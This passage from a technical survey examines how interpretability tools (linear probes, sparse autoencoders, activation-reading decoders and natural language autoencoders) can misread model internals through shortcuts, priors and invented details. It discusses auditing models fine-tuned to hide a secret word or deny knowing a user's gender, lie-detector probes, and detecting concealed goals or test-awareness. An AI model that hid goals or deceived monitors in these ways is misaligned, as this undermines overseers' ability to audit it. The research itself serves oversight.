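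More recent control tasks test whether probes rely on a particular default, such as the usual outcome for a position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the margin was positive for all 50. This is good evidence that the probes use more than each position's success rate.

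### Shortcuts that hold in the training data

A selective probe can still read the wrong thing. Suppose that every harmful request in the training data has a certain phrasing and no harmless one does. Harm and phrasing then predict the label equally well, so the penalty on the weights decides between them. The smallest weights that give the required scores are proportional to how far each cue moves the activation. If phrasing moves it by $s_p$ and harm by $s_h$, in perpendicular directions, phrasing supplies a share

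$$\frac{s_p^2}{s_p^2+s_h^2}$$

of the score. A cue that moves the activation three times as far supplies nine tenths of the score. If harmful training texts score +10 and harmless ones −10, a harmless request in the usual harmful phrasing gets $9-1=+8$. The probe flags it almost as confidently as a real one.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful request but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested a probe, a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on one set of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. It correctly classified 99.5% of the original harmful requests but only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the telltale phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. On data similar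 to the training data, a simple word-counting method did nearly as well as the probes, mostly scoring above 95%, which suggests that classifying those datasets requires little more than word counts.

The recovery to 96% is less impressive than it looks because probes of this kind may label most unfamiliar text harmless. They would then score well on harmless paraphrases without detecting anything about them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes on a different set of harmful questions and tested them on new datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B probe was still 94.2% accurate on unfamiliar harmless text but caught only 7.5% and 15.2% of the harmful requests in two new collections. The paraphrase experiment does show that phrasing triggered the false alarms.

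Scoring below chance suggests that a probe relies on a shortcut, because a probe that had only lost its signal would rank cases at random, with an AUROC near 0.5. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates probes meant to separate answers a model believes from answers it doesn't. In a test designed to separate truth from compliance with instructions, every earlier probe but one scored below chance, and the exception had its scores inverted throughout. A new probe, whose training examples included instructions that conflicted with the truth, ranked every case correctly. The activations evidently contained the information, but the earlier probes had combined it with a misleading cue.

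Better training data doesn't always remove a shortcut. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on a prompt set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On that set, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

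### Probes on new kinds of input

Probes trained on many datasets can still do worse on a new one. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained five types of probe on 29 public datasets to detect malicious prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on new examples from those datasets. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the five types had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, and results varied widely with the dataset left out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's models do worse on very long inputs and on conversations with many turns.

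A drop like this could mean that the new activations hold less information, or that the probe learned a relationship that no longer applies. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by refitting probes. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers are reliable, and scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. On short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 when they trained it on a mixture that left that dataset out, and between 0.26 and 0.35 after larger shifts. On long answers, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less. Linear probes refitted on each kind of data did well, so the activations still held the information.

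When a language model judged which answers were correct, the scores for short answers fell less, from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55. The choice of layer also mattered, and probes on the top layer did much worse after a shift. But the probability the model gives its own answer, which needs no probe training, scored 0.57 on short answers. The middle-layer probe beat that only on data like its training data.

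Probes sometimes transfer. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model has mixed up details in its prompt. Without refitting, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10 when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed, and it did better for all six models under each change. Those changes leave the task intact, whereas a new dataset can change the phrasing, topic and label at once. It seems reasonable to trust a probe for the kinds of variation its builders have tested.

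### Why frequent concepts get features

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder with feature strengths $f$ rebuilds the activation $h$ as

$$\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two common designs. A JumpReLU autoencoder minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_0$, where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths.

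Suppose that a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and, when it does, adds a component of length $a$ in a direction of its own. Without a feature for it, the autoencoder loses $a^2$ in squared error each time. With a feature, it pays $\lambda$ instead. The average saving is

$$p\,(a^2-\lambda).$$

With unlimited features, a sparse autoencoder could reduce its loss by giving a feature to every concept with $a^2>\lambda$, however rare. But the number of features is fixed, so including one concept can mean leaving out another. Ignoring $\lambda$, a feature for a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens with $a=2$ reduces the average loss per token by 0.04. For a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, the reduction is only 0.0001, even with $a=10$. A concept that rare also provides few examples to learn from, about 100 in 100 million training tokens.

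Engels and colleagues cite a study at Anthropic by Templeton and others, which looked at groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether the autoencoder learned a feature for it. An auditor can therefore miss rare concepts. If the autoencoder has no feature for "concealed goal", the concept can't appear in the list of active features, which will at best describe something broader and more familiar. *Decoding Dark Matter* addresses this directly by building specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts.

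The $a^2$ in the formula introduces a second bias. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary training accounts only for the size of activations and not their effect on later computation, so it neglects features with small values that strongly influence the output. A faint suspicion of being tested could be such a feature if it changed the model's behaviour, even if the suspicion were common.

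Some autoencoders penalize the total strength of the features instead of their number, which adds a further bias toward low strengths. For a single feature of true strength $a$, the loss $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. Strengths above $\lambda/2$ are therefore underestimated by $\lambda/2$, and smaller ones are set to zero. Unlike the shrinkage in the normal model, this would occur even with a perfect reading.

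### Is the error random?

If the error $h-\hat h$ were random noise, it should affect the model's predictions about as much as any other change of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, using two million tokens. He replaced activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original, then measured the change in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for reconstructions as for random points. For the output of attention layers alone, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

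Uniformly random directions were an easy comparison because they ignore the fact that real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length. Steps in these directions changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did. The match was almost exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. The errors are therefore not unusually destructive, and their effect is closer to replacing some of one activation's content with another's than to adding uniform noise.

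Gurnee also checked whether the tokens with the largest gaps were rare. They looked unusual to him, but he found no correlation between a token's frequency and the size of its gap. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that unusual inputs give worse results. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because a rare concept can arise on a common word.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from the activation it reconstructs. If the autoencoder has no feature for some direction, the error contains whatever the activation holds along that direction, so a linear formula can predict it, unlike independent noise. They collected about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear regressions on 150,000, and tested them on the rest. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared size of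 the error, and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error itself. The activation predicted the error's size better than the number of active features or the model's loss did, and better than the token's identity except in the first few layers. Larger autoencoders also had large errors mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

General shrinkage alone does not explain the predictable part of the error. Engels and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors were about 10% shorter than the originals. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

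Some shrinkage is what one should expect from any good reconstruction. When the rebuilt vector is the average of all activations that share its code, its variance equals the original variance minus the remaining squared error. An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance will then rebuild vectors that typically lie about 11% closer to the mean activation. This is the posterior mean again, in many dimensions. (Engels and colleagues measured length and not distance from the mean, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.)

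This account doesn't explain all of the error. At a fixed number of active features, the part that a linear formula can't predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew. A slower, more careful method of choosing feature strengths cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left this part almost unchanged. The abstract of the journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a type of "introduced error" to help explain such results, though another version of the abstract omits the term. Error that the autoencoder introduces would be closer to adding content that isn't in the activation than to leaving content out.

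The error also affects the model's behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Removing the error terms from the model's main activations hurt a feature-based account of the task much more than removing those of individual components. In a remark about earlier work, the report also describes error terms as especially influential on rare or complex prompts, but it gives no measurement of this.

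These tests are strong evidence that the errors are systematic, but weaker evidence that they favour typical content, because a predictable error could omit common and rare material alike. The finding that features follow frequency is more direct evidence of that preference. Chance also contributes to the errors, as Paulo and Belrose's comparison showed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged before the features agree across random seeds, so a low reconstruction error doesn't mean that a second run would miss the same content.

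### Whether linear readers invent less

A probe outputs only a score on a question somebody chose. The score can be wrong, but a probe can't add details such as the name of a king or a line about a white jacket, and its false alarms are easy to count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the drawback of restricted output for sparse autoencoders, which can express an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary, with gaps that are hard to foresee. Text explanations don't have this limit, but they can also describe things that aren't in the activation.

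Dingeto compared linear probes with text explainers on the same activations. On synthetic stories, the linear heads decoded nothing about details that appeared only after the point where the activations were read, but a text explainer filled those details in anyway. On Pythia-160M, a newly trained probe was compared with a verbalizer that listed words from the preceding text. When the probe was set to find the same share of the words present as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the words it reported were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer. A linear head could read the right words from the internal state of a redesigned verbalizer, but that verbalizer's written output was no more accurate than before. The extra errors therefore seem to arise when the explainer turns the information it has decoded into text.

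The test favours the probe because Dingeto had trained the target model to keep exactly these words linearly readable, and because the probe had a closed list to check. Probes do not help with open questions, where nobody has compiled such a list.

A sparse autoencoder falls between the two. Its feature strengths come from a fixed calculation, but when a language model names the features, the model's prior can affect the names. For example, the event-handling feature's original generic label came from the naming step, since the feature's direction was specific enough for Pepper and colleagues to obtain a correct label from it.

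## Question-answering decoders that draw on their own knowledge

A question-answering decoder is far more convenient than a probe because it takes any question in plain English, while a probe answers only one question fixed in advance. But the decoder may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations, just as almost any language model could complete the rhyme about the carrot.

### From an activation to an answer

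One of the texts that Li and colleagues used is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". To find out what Llama-3.1-8B has encoded about the currency, a researcher runs the model on the text and saves its activations at one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the decoder, such as "The official currency of x", where "x" is a placeholder. At a chosen layer of the decoder, the researcher's code replaces the vector at the placeholder with a saved activation, and the remaining layers continue from there. Each token the decoder generates in its answer can draw on the placeholder position just as it draws on ordinary words.

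The main methods differ in what they insert and in whether anyone trains the decoder.

| Method | What goes in | How it goes in | Training of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | The activation of one token | Replaces the decoder's vector at a chosen layer | None |
| LatentQA | The activations of all tokens in the text | Replace the decoder's vectors at its first layer | Questions about an assistant's instructions |
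| Activation Oracles | One activation or many | Added to the decoder's vectors after its second layer | About a million varied examples |

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training when the decoder and the target are the same model, because a model can already process its own activations to some extent. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) fine-tunes the decoder on conversations in which an assistant has hidden instructions, for example to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

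Activation Oracles extend LatentQA to more kinds of question. If $v$ is the saved activation and $h$ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, the new vector is

$$h'=h+\|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the vector at each placeholder because, when they replaced that vector instead, the vectors at the placeholders grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training. Dividing by $\|v\|$ puts activations from different layers on the same scale. It also discards the activation's length, so an oracle can't use length to tell a weak activation from a strong one.

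### A baseline that sees only the text

Li and colleagues first tested decoders on a benchmark from earlier work. Each question asks for a fact about something mentioned in a text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question, without activations or special training.

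With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only model both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. On Llama, the LatentQA decoder did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). The text-only model tends to be wordy, so it probably lost some points to the 20-token limit.

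The decoder never sees the text, so it must get "New Zealand" from the activations. But either the target or the decoder could have recalled that the country's currency is the New Zealand dollar. A model with no access to the target's internals can get the same average score, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a decoder reports what the target knows.

### Recovering the text from the activations

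The decoder could be answering by text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and answering from the recovered text. To test whether the activations contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, it reconstructed new texts almost word for word. When they gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary Llama model, it averaged 0.64 again, so text inversion could account for the LatentQA decoder's whole score.

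Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow became a sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan. The sentence structure stayed the same, but the stadium was replaced by a better-known one and the first names by more common ones. The errors seem to tend toward more typical details, although a few printed examples can't establish how often this happens.

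This shows only that decoders could work by text inversion. The training data for Activation Oracles gives a further reason to suspect that they do. In about 600,000 of the million examples, the oracle has to write the words that came before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues used mostly single activations in their yes-or-no training tasks, because an oracle that receives the whole sequence can often recover the text and answer from that.

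### Facts that contradict a stereotype

A cleaner test requires facts that the target has learned but the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They used language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and fine-tuned the target on these texts. During the test, the target's input was only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to complete "The country of origin for x". Text inversion could therefore recover the name but not the country.

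The researchers made three versions of the dataset. In the stereotyped version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket. In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the attributes move between people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the invented version, the names and places are made up too, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

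In the stereotyped version, a decoder answers "Pakistan" whether it reads the learned fact or recovers only the name and guesses. Shuffling separates these cases because the target has now learned "France", while a guess from the name would still be "Pakistan". An answer of "Pakistan" therefore indicates that the decoder guessed from the name. The table gives the share of correct countries for Llama-3.1-8B.

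| Facts the target learned | Text-only model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled and invented rows rule out the possibility that the LatentQA decoder scored 0.72 on the stereotyped version by reading the target's memory. Someone who ran only that version would probably conclude that it did, because it scores twice as high as the text-only model. The contrast was even sharper with Ministral-8B, where the decoder named every country correctly in the stereotyped version, 1% in the shuffled version and none in the invented one. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore not enough to show that a decoder reads the target's memory. Here the decoder's advantage came at least partly from its training to give short answers, whereas the text-only model often rambled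 or declined to answer.

Li and colleagues then scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled target against the original, stereotyped facts. Its accuracy on countries was 0.94, compared with 0.03 against the facts the target had actually learned. Nearly all of its wrong answers were therefore the specific answer that the name suggests. This is about as direct as evidence gets for the claim that wrong outputs tend to be typical answers. (The 0.94 is also higher than the 0.72 for a target that had learned the stereotypes as facts, so what the target learned seems to have helped little, if at all.)

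The pattern is weaker for other attributes. The decoder's answers about the shuffled target matched the stereotyped facts more often than the learned ones for music (0.49 against 0.06), board games (0.42 against 0.01) and sports (0.36 against 0.08). For food, the figures were only 0.17 and 0.03, so most wrong answers matched neither. A different Pakistani dish would still be a typical answer for Mohammad Aziz, but the scoring wouldn't count it as a match.

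Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, training a decoder on a larger set of invented people and applying it to an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered them. A decoder that only reported the target's knowledge should score about zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45 depending on the attribute, and 0.27 on average. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Whether guessed or remembered, the correct answers must have come from the decoder, since the target didn't have the facts.

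This reversed case may worry auditors more. A decoder that has learned about a suspected flaw from documents could attribute it to a model that doesn't have the flaw. The same concern applies to the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, where the explainer's weights also held knowledge of the invented Oxford study.

### Whether the activations held the facts

A decoder can't read information that isn't in the activation. Li and colleagues confirmed that their target model had learned the invented facts by having it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which it did with the right country 86% of the time. However, the activations they gave the decoder came from the first half of the network, while the target read only "My name is" and a name. A model may well store someone's favourite drink in its weights without retrieving it until the text makes it relevant.

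They tested this with linear probes, using 200 invented people whose attributes had at most ten possible values each. They fitted the probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 0.25, and a LatentQA decoder that had also been trained on facts about the 160 people averaged 0.24. A probe has no world knowledge, so its low score suggests that the activations held little that a simple method could extract. But 160 examples are very few for activations with 4,096 entries, and the researchers penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. Such a penalty can push predictions toward the base rate, so more examples might have revealed more.

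The zeros in the invented version are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. The decoder may have failed to read the facts, or the activations may not have contained them. To answer correctly, the decoder would also have had to produce words like "Veloria" that it had never seen.

The 0.94 is harder to explain away. It shows that the answers came from the decoder's prior, but not that the decoder gave the prior too much weight. If the activation held the name and nothing about the country, "Pakistan" was the best available guess, just as the base rate is the best output for a probe with no signal. To show that the decoder relied too heavily on its prior, one would need to know how much evidence for "France" the activation contained. In either case, someone relying on the answer can't tell from it whether the decoder guessed or read the activation.

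Patchscopes has a different problem, which is generous scoring. Li and colleagues followed earlier work in inserting each activation into every one of the decoder's 32 layers in turn and counting the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 0.28.$$

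In the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. These scores may not show that it read the activations, because a text-only model given 32 attempts at the same questions scored 0.19 on both. Patchscopes' results were also unstable. On the earlier benchmark, its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same experiments one after another instead of in parallel.

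All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues leave open whether decoders built from larger models would be more faithful.

### What more varied training changes

In the main reply to these results, Karvonen and colleagues argue that earlier decoders were trained on too narrow a set of tasks, and that oracles trained on more varied data can report facts that exist only in the target model's weights.

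They tested this on their own version of the shuffled dataset, covering 100 people, because the original was not public. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B on the shuffled facts, but the oracles had been trained to read only the original models. An untrained decoder was about 5% accurate, compared with about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but oracles with less varied training did equally well, within the margin of error. The Haiku result therefore supports the claim that oracles can recover such facts, but doesn't support attributing this to varied training.

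The 14% should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a given value, so an oracle that always named the same food would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. A few popular sports may be easier to guess. Stereotypes wouldn't help, since shuffling breaks the link between names and facts. So it seems likely that the open models' oracles read some of the facts, and very likely that the Haiku oracle did.

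But the accuracy figures don't show how the oracles answered in the 65% to 86% of cases they got wrong. An oracle could read the learned fact in one case out of seven and answer from the stereotype in the other six. Scoring the answers against the original facts, as Li and colleagues did, would show whether more varied training makes the oracles rely less on the stereotype or only adds some correct answers.

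The low scores may also reflect what the targets encoded. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person's favourite sport is hockey. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not robustly encode the facts. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models themselves. The answer to half of those questions was "yes", so an oracle couldn't do well by always giving the same answer.

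Tests on models trained to conceal a word give stronger evidence that the oracle reads information from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An oracle that always named the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time if the words counted equally.

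Other copies had learned to treat the user as male or as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When such a copy processed the question "What gender do you have on file for me?", the oracle identified the gender about 97% of the time. Neither the question nor the oracle's own weights could reveal which gender a particular copy had learned, so the oracle must have read it from the activations.

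These successes are compatible with the failures on the persona datasets. An explainer that combines a prior with a reading should follow the reading when the signal is strong and fall back on the prior when it is weak. Fine-tuning a model to act on a single gender in every conversation probably leaves a strong signal, and there are only two possible answers, whereas one person's favourite drink among hundreds of learned facts probably leaves a faint one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their targets are simplified, because each was deliberately given a narrow behaviour. The signal from an ordinary model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested might be closer to either case.

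### When a question calls for a missing detail

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* examines how decoders answer questions about details they can barely read from an activation. The researchers retrained three kinds of decoder on the same question-and-answer pairs: a LatentQA decoder, an Activation Oracle, and a Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV), which passes the activation through a trained adapter. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B on 250 one-sentence summaries of notes on ten fictitious patients. Each decoder received only the activation at the last token and answered questions about the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one further finding. The "no context" column gives the score without any information about the patient.

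| | UAV | LatentQA | Activation Oracle | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Correct sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Age within two years | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Main complaint | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Further finding | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The decoders clearly extracted some information from the activations, since they almost always got the sex right and did far better than the baseline on the main complaint. But they supplied a name as readily as a sex, even though the names were almost always wrong. The baseline's guesses about sex and age were right 70% and 20% of the time, but it never made up a name, so a language model doesn't have to invent one when asked. Measuring the decoders' own priors would require giving each decoder an uninformative activation and seeing which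 names it produced, since the baseline doesn't measure those priors.

The decoders' tendency to answer probably comes largely from their training, which used about 330,000 questions, each paired with an answer drawn from the text. This training doesn't reward a decoder for responding that the activation lacks the answer. On ordinary test texts, the three decoders answered at least 99.9% of questions, but their average correctness scores were between 0.42 and 0.49 out of 1.

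If the names came from the prior, most should be common. The paper doesn't report how often each name occurs, but its appendix gives the decoders' answers for three patients. For a Ms. Montgomery, two decoders answered "Ms. Smith", which fits. The Activation Oracle answered "NAME_1", which looks like a placeholder from an anonymised chat log, and its training data did include chat logs. For a Mrs Wicks, the answers were "Mrs. GD" and, twice, "Mrs. G". The third patient was called Mr. Smith, but none of the decoders gave that name.

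The evidence on common names is therefore thin and mixed. The scoring also counted initials and placeholders as invented names, so the Activation Oracle's 99% figure doesn't mean it gave 99% of patients a realistic false name.

The same examples suggest that a question can determine what kind of detail a decoder invents. The question about the further finding was "what medication, associated symptom, or history finding is mentioned?" None of the three summaries describes the patient as taking a medication, but all nine answers named one, and four named warfarin, a common blood thinner. This fits the idea that the decoder took the category from the question and filled it with something familiar. The researchers chose these examples partly because their own method did at least as well as the others on them, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

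Their own system first writes a text without seeing any question, then has a separate model answer from that text. It invented names only 6% to 10% of the time. It was no better at finding the right name, succeeding in at most 3% of cases, so most of the improvement came from leaving the name out. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the question.

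Decoders can also describe unusual content as something ordinary. In another test, the target read harmful requests, and the decoders had to describe what the user wanted. One user asked for a podcast script arguing that women are inferior to men. The Activation Oracle described this as a request for points to discuss "with their wife about getting a dog". When a user asked about a herb that an online practitioner had promoted as a cure for all illnesses, two decoders described a question about something a doctor had prescribed. An auditor who received only these answers would have had no reason to look further. These are selected failures, and the decoders' average scores for the user's intent were between 0.54 and 0.66.

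### Rewording the question

If an answer came entirely from the activation, the wording of the question shouldn't matter much. Li and colleagues tried four rewordings of each question in the factual benchmark. The LatentQA decoder's accuracy fell by 0.044 on average, but on questions about which country a dish comes from, one slight rewording cut performance by as much as 60%. For the New Zealand coin, the decoder answered with the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "official currency" and the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit".

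The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Li and colleagues added wrong suggestions to their questions, some tentative and some insistent. When the question tentatively suggested that the coin's currency was the forint, the decoder corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When the question insisted that it must be the shekel, the decoder replied, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." Decoders were more likely to reject a false suggestion about a familiar country such as the United States than about a less familiar one such as Ukraine. This would be expected if a suggestion makes its answer more likely and a decoder needs strong evidence, or strong knowledge of its own, to reject it.

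An auditor's questions, such as "Is the model hiding a goal?", often contain suggestions too. A decoder's training also helps least with these questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train these decoders only on questions whose answers they already know, so answering any other question depends on generalisation. Auditors' questions require this generalisation because nobody has a large collection of activations with verified labels for what a model is concealing.

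Practitioners who have tried oracles on their own safety tasks report that the oracles are hard to use. Many answers are too vague to be clearly right or wrong, and others contain invented details. When an answer is right, the nearby text often explains it just as well as the activation does.

Trying several wordings helps only if there is a way to choose between the answers. For their tests on secret-keeping models, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts with known answers. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so if one wording yields an answer that describes a hidden goal and another doesn't, the auditor needs evidence from outside the decoder to decide which answer to believe.

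## False details in natural language autoencoder explanations

Most of the names, quotations and other specifics in the explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are false. The verbalizer learns to supply such specifics during training, which corrects them only where that improves the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still treat these explanations as stronger evidence than an oracle's answers to pointed questions, because the NLA's fixed prompt suggests no answer.

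### Two stages of training

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. A copy has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated text. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to write the description from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

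Claude sees the whole text when it writes a description, but the verbalizer gets only one vector. In one example, a text about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea breaks off partway through the word "Joseon". Claude's description mentions arrests on "November 15, 1519" and quotes the heading "What is their crime?" The verbalizer has to learn to write all this from the activation at "Jos". The descriptions it imitates contain dates, so if the activation doesn't hold the date, the verbalizer gets the lowest loss by writing dates that are common in descriptions of similar activations. The warm start therefore trains it to give specific details even when it can't read them from the activation.

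In the second stage, reinforcement learning replaces imitation. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer samples a group of explanations, and the reconstructor turns each explanation $z$ into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define the reward $r(h,z)$ as minus the logarithm of the error between this vector and $h$, so the reward increases as the vector gets closer to $h$. Each training step makes the better-scoring explanations more likely and trains the reconstructor on the new explanations.

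The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for always predicting the mean activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward does not depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To keep the explanations fluent, the researchers also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the current verbalizer and the warm-started one.

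### What the reward leaves undecided

We can work out where this training leads if we hold the reconstructor fixed and consider one activation. The verbalizer's probabilities $\pi(z\mid h)$ should maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid h)\,r(h,z)-\beta\sum_z \pi(z\mid h)\log\frac{\pi(z\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{warm}}(z\mid h)}.$$

Now define a candidate solution, in which $Z(h)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

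$$\pi^*(z\mid h)=\frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{warm}}(z\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,z)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{warm}})+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for $r$ in the first equation, $\pi_{\text{warm}}$ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(h)-\beta\sum_z \pi(z\mid h)\log\frac{\pi(z\mid h)}{\pi^*(z\mid h)}.$$

The remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For any two explanations, the odds are

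$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1\mid h)}{\pi^*(z_2\mid h)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{warm}}(z_1\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{warm}}(z_2\mid h)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,z_1)-r(h,z_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two explanations earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds are exactly what they were after the warm start.

Suppose a text is about King Jungjong, but the warm-started verbalizer writes "Sejong", the most famous king of the dynasty, five times as often as "Jungjong" in otherwise identical explanations. If the reconstructor produces the same vector from both versions, the fully trained verbalizer will still write "Sejong" five times as often. "Jungjong" would become more likely only if its reward were higher by at least $\beta\log 5\approx 1.6\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, the correct name would have to reduce the reconstruction error by about 15%, which a single name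 in a paragraph probably seldom does.

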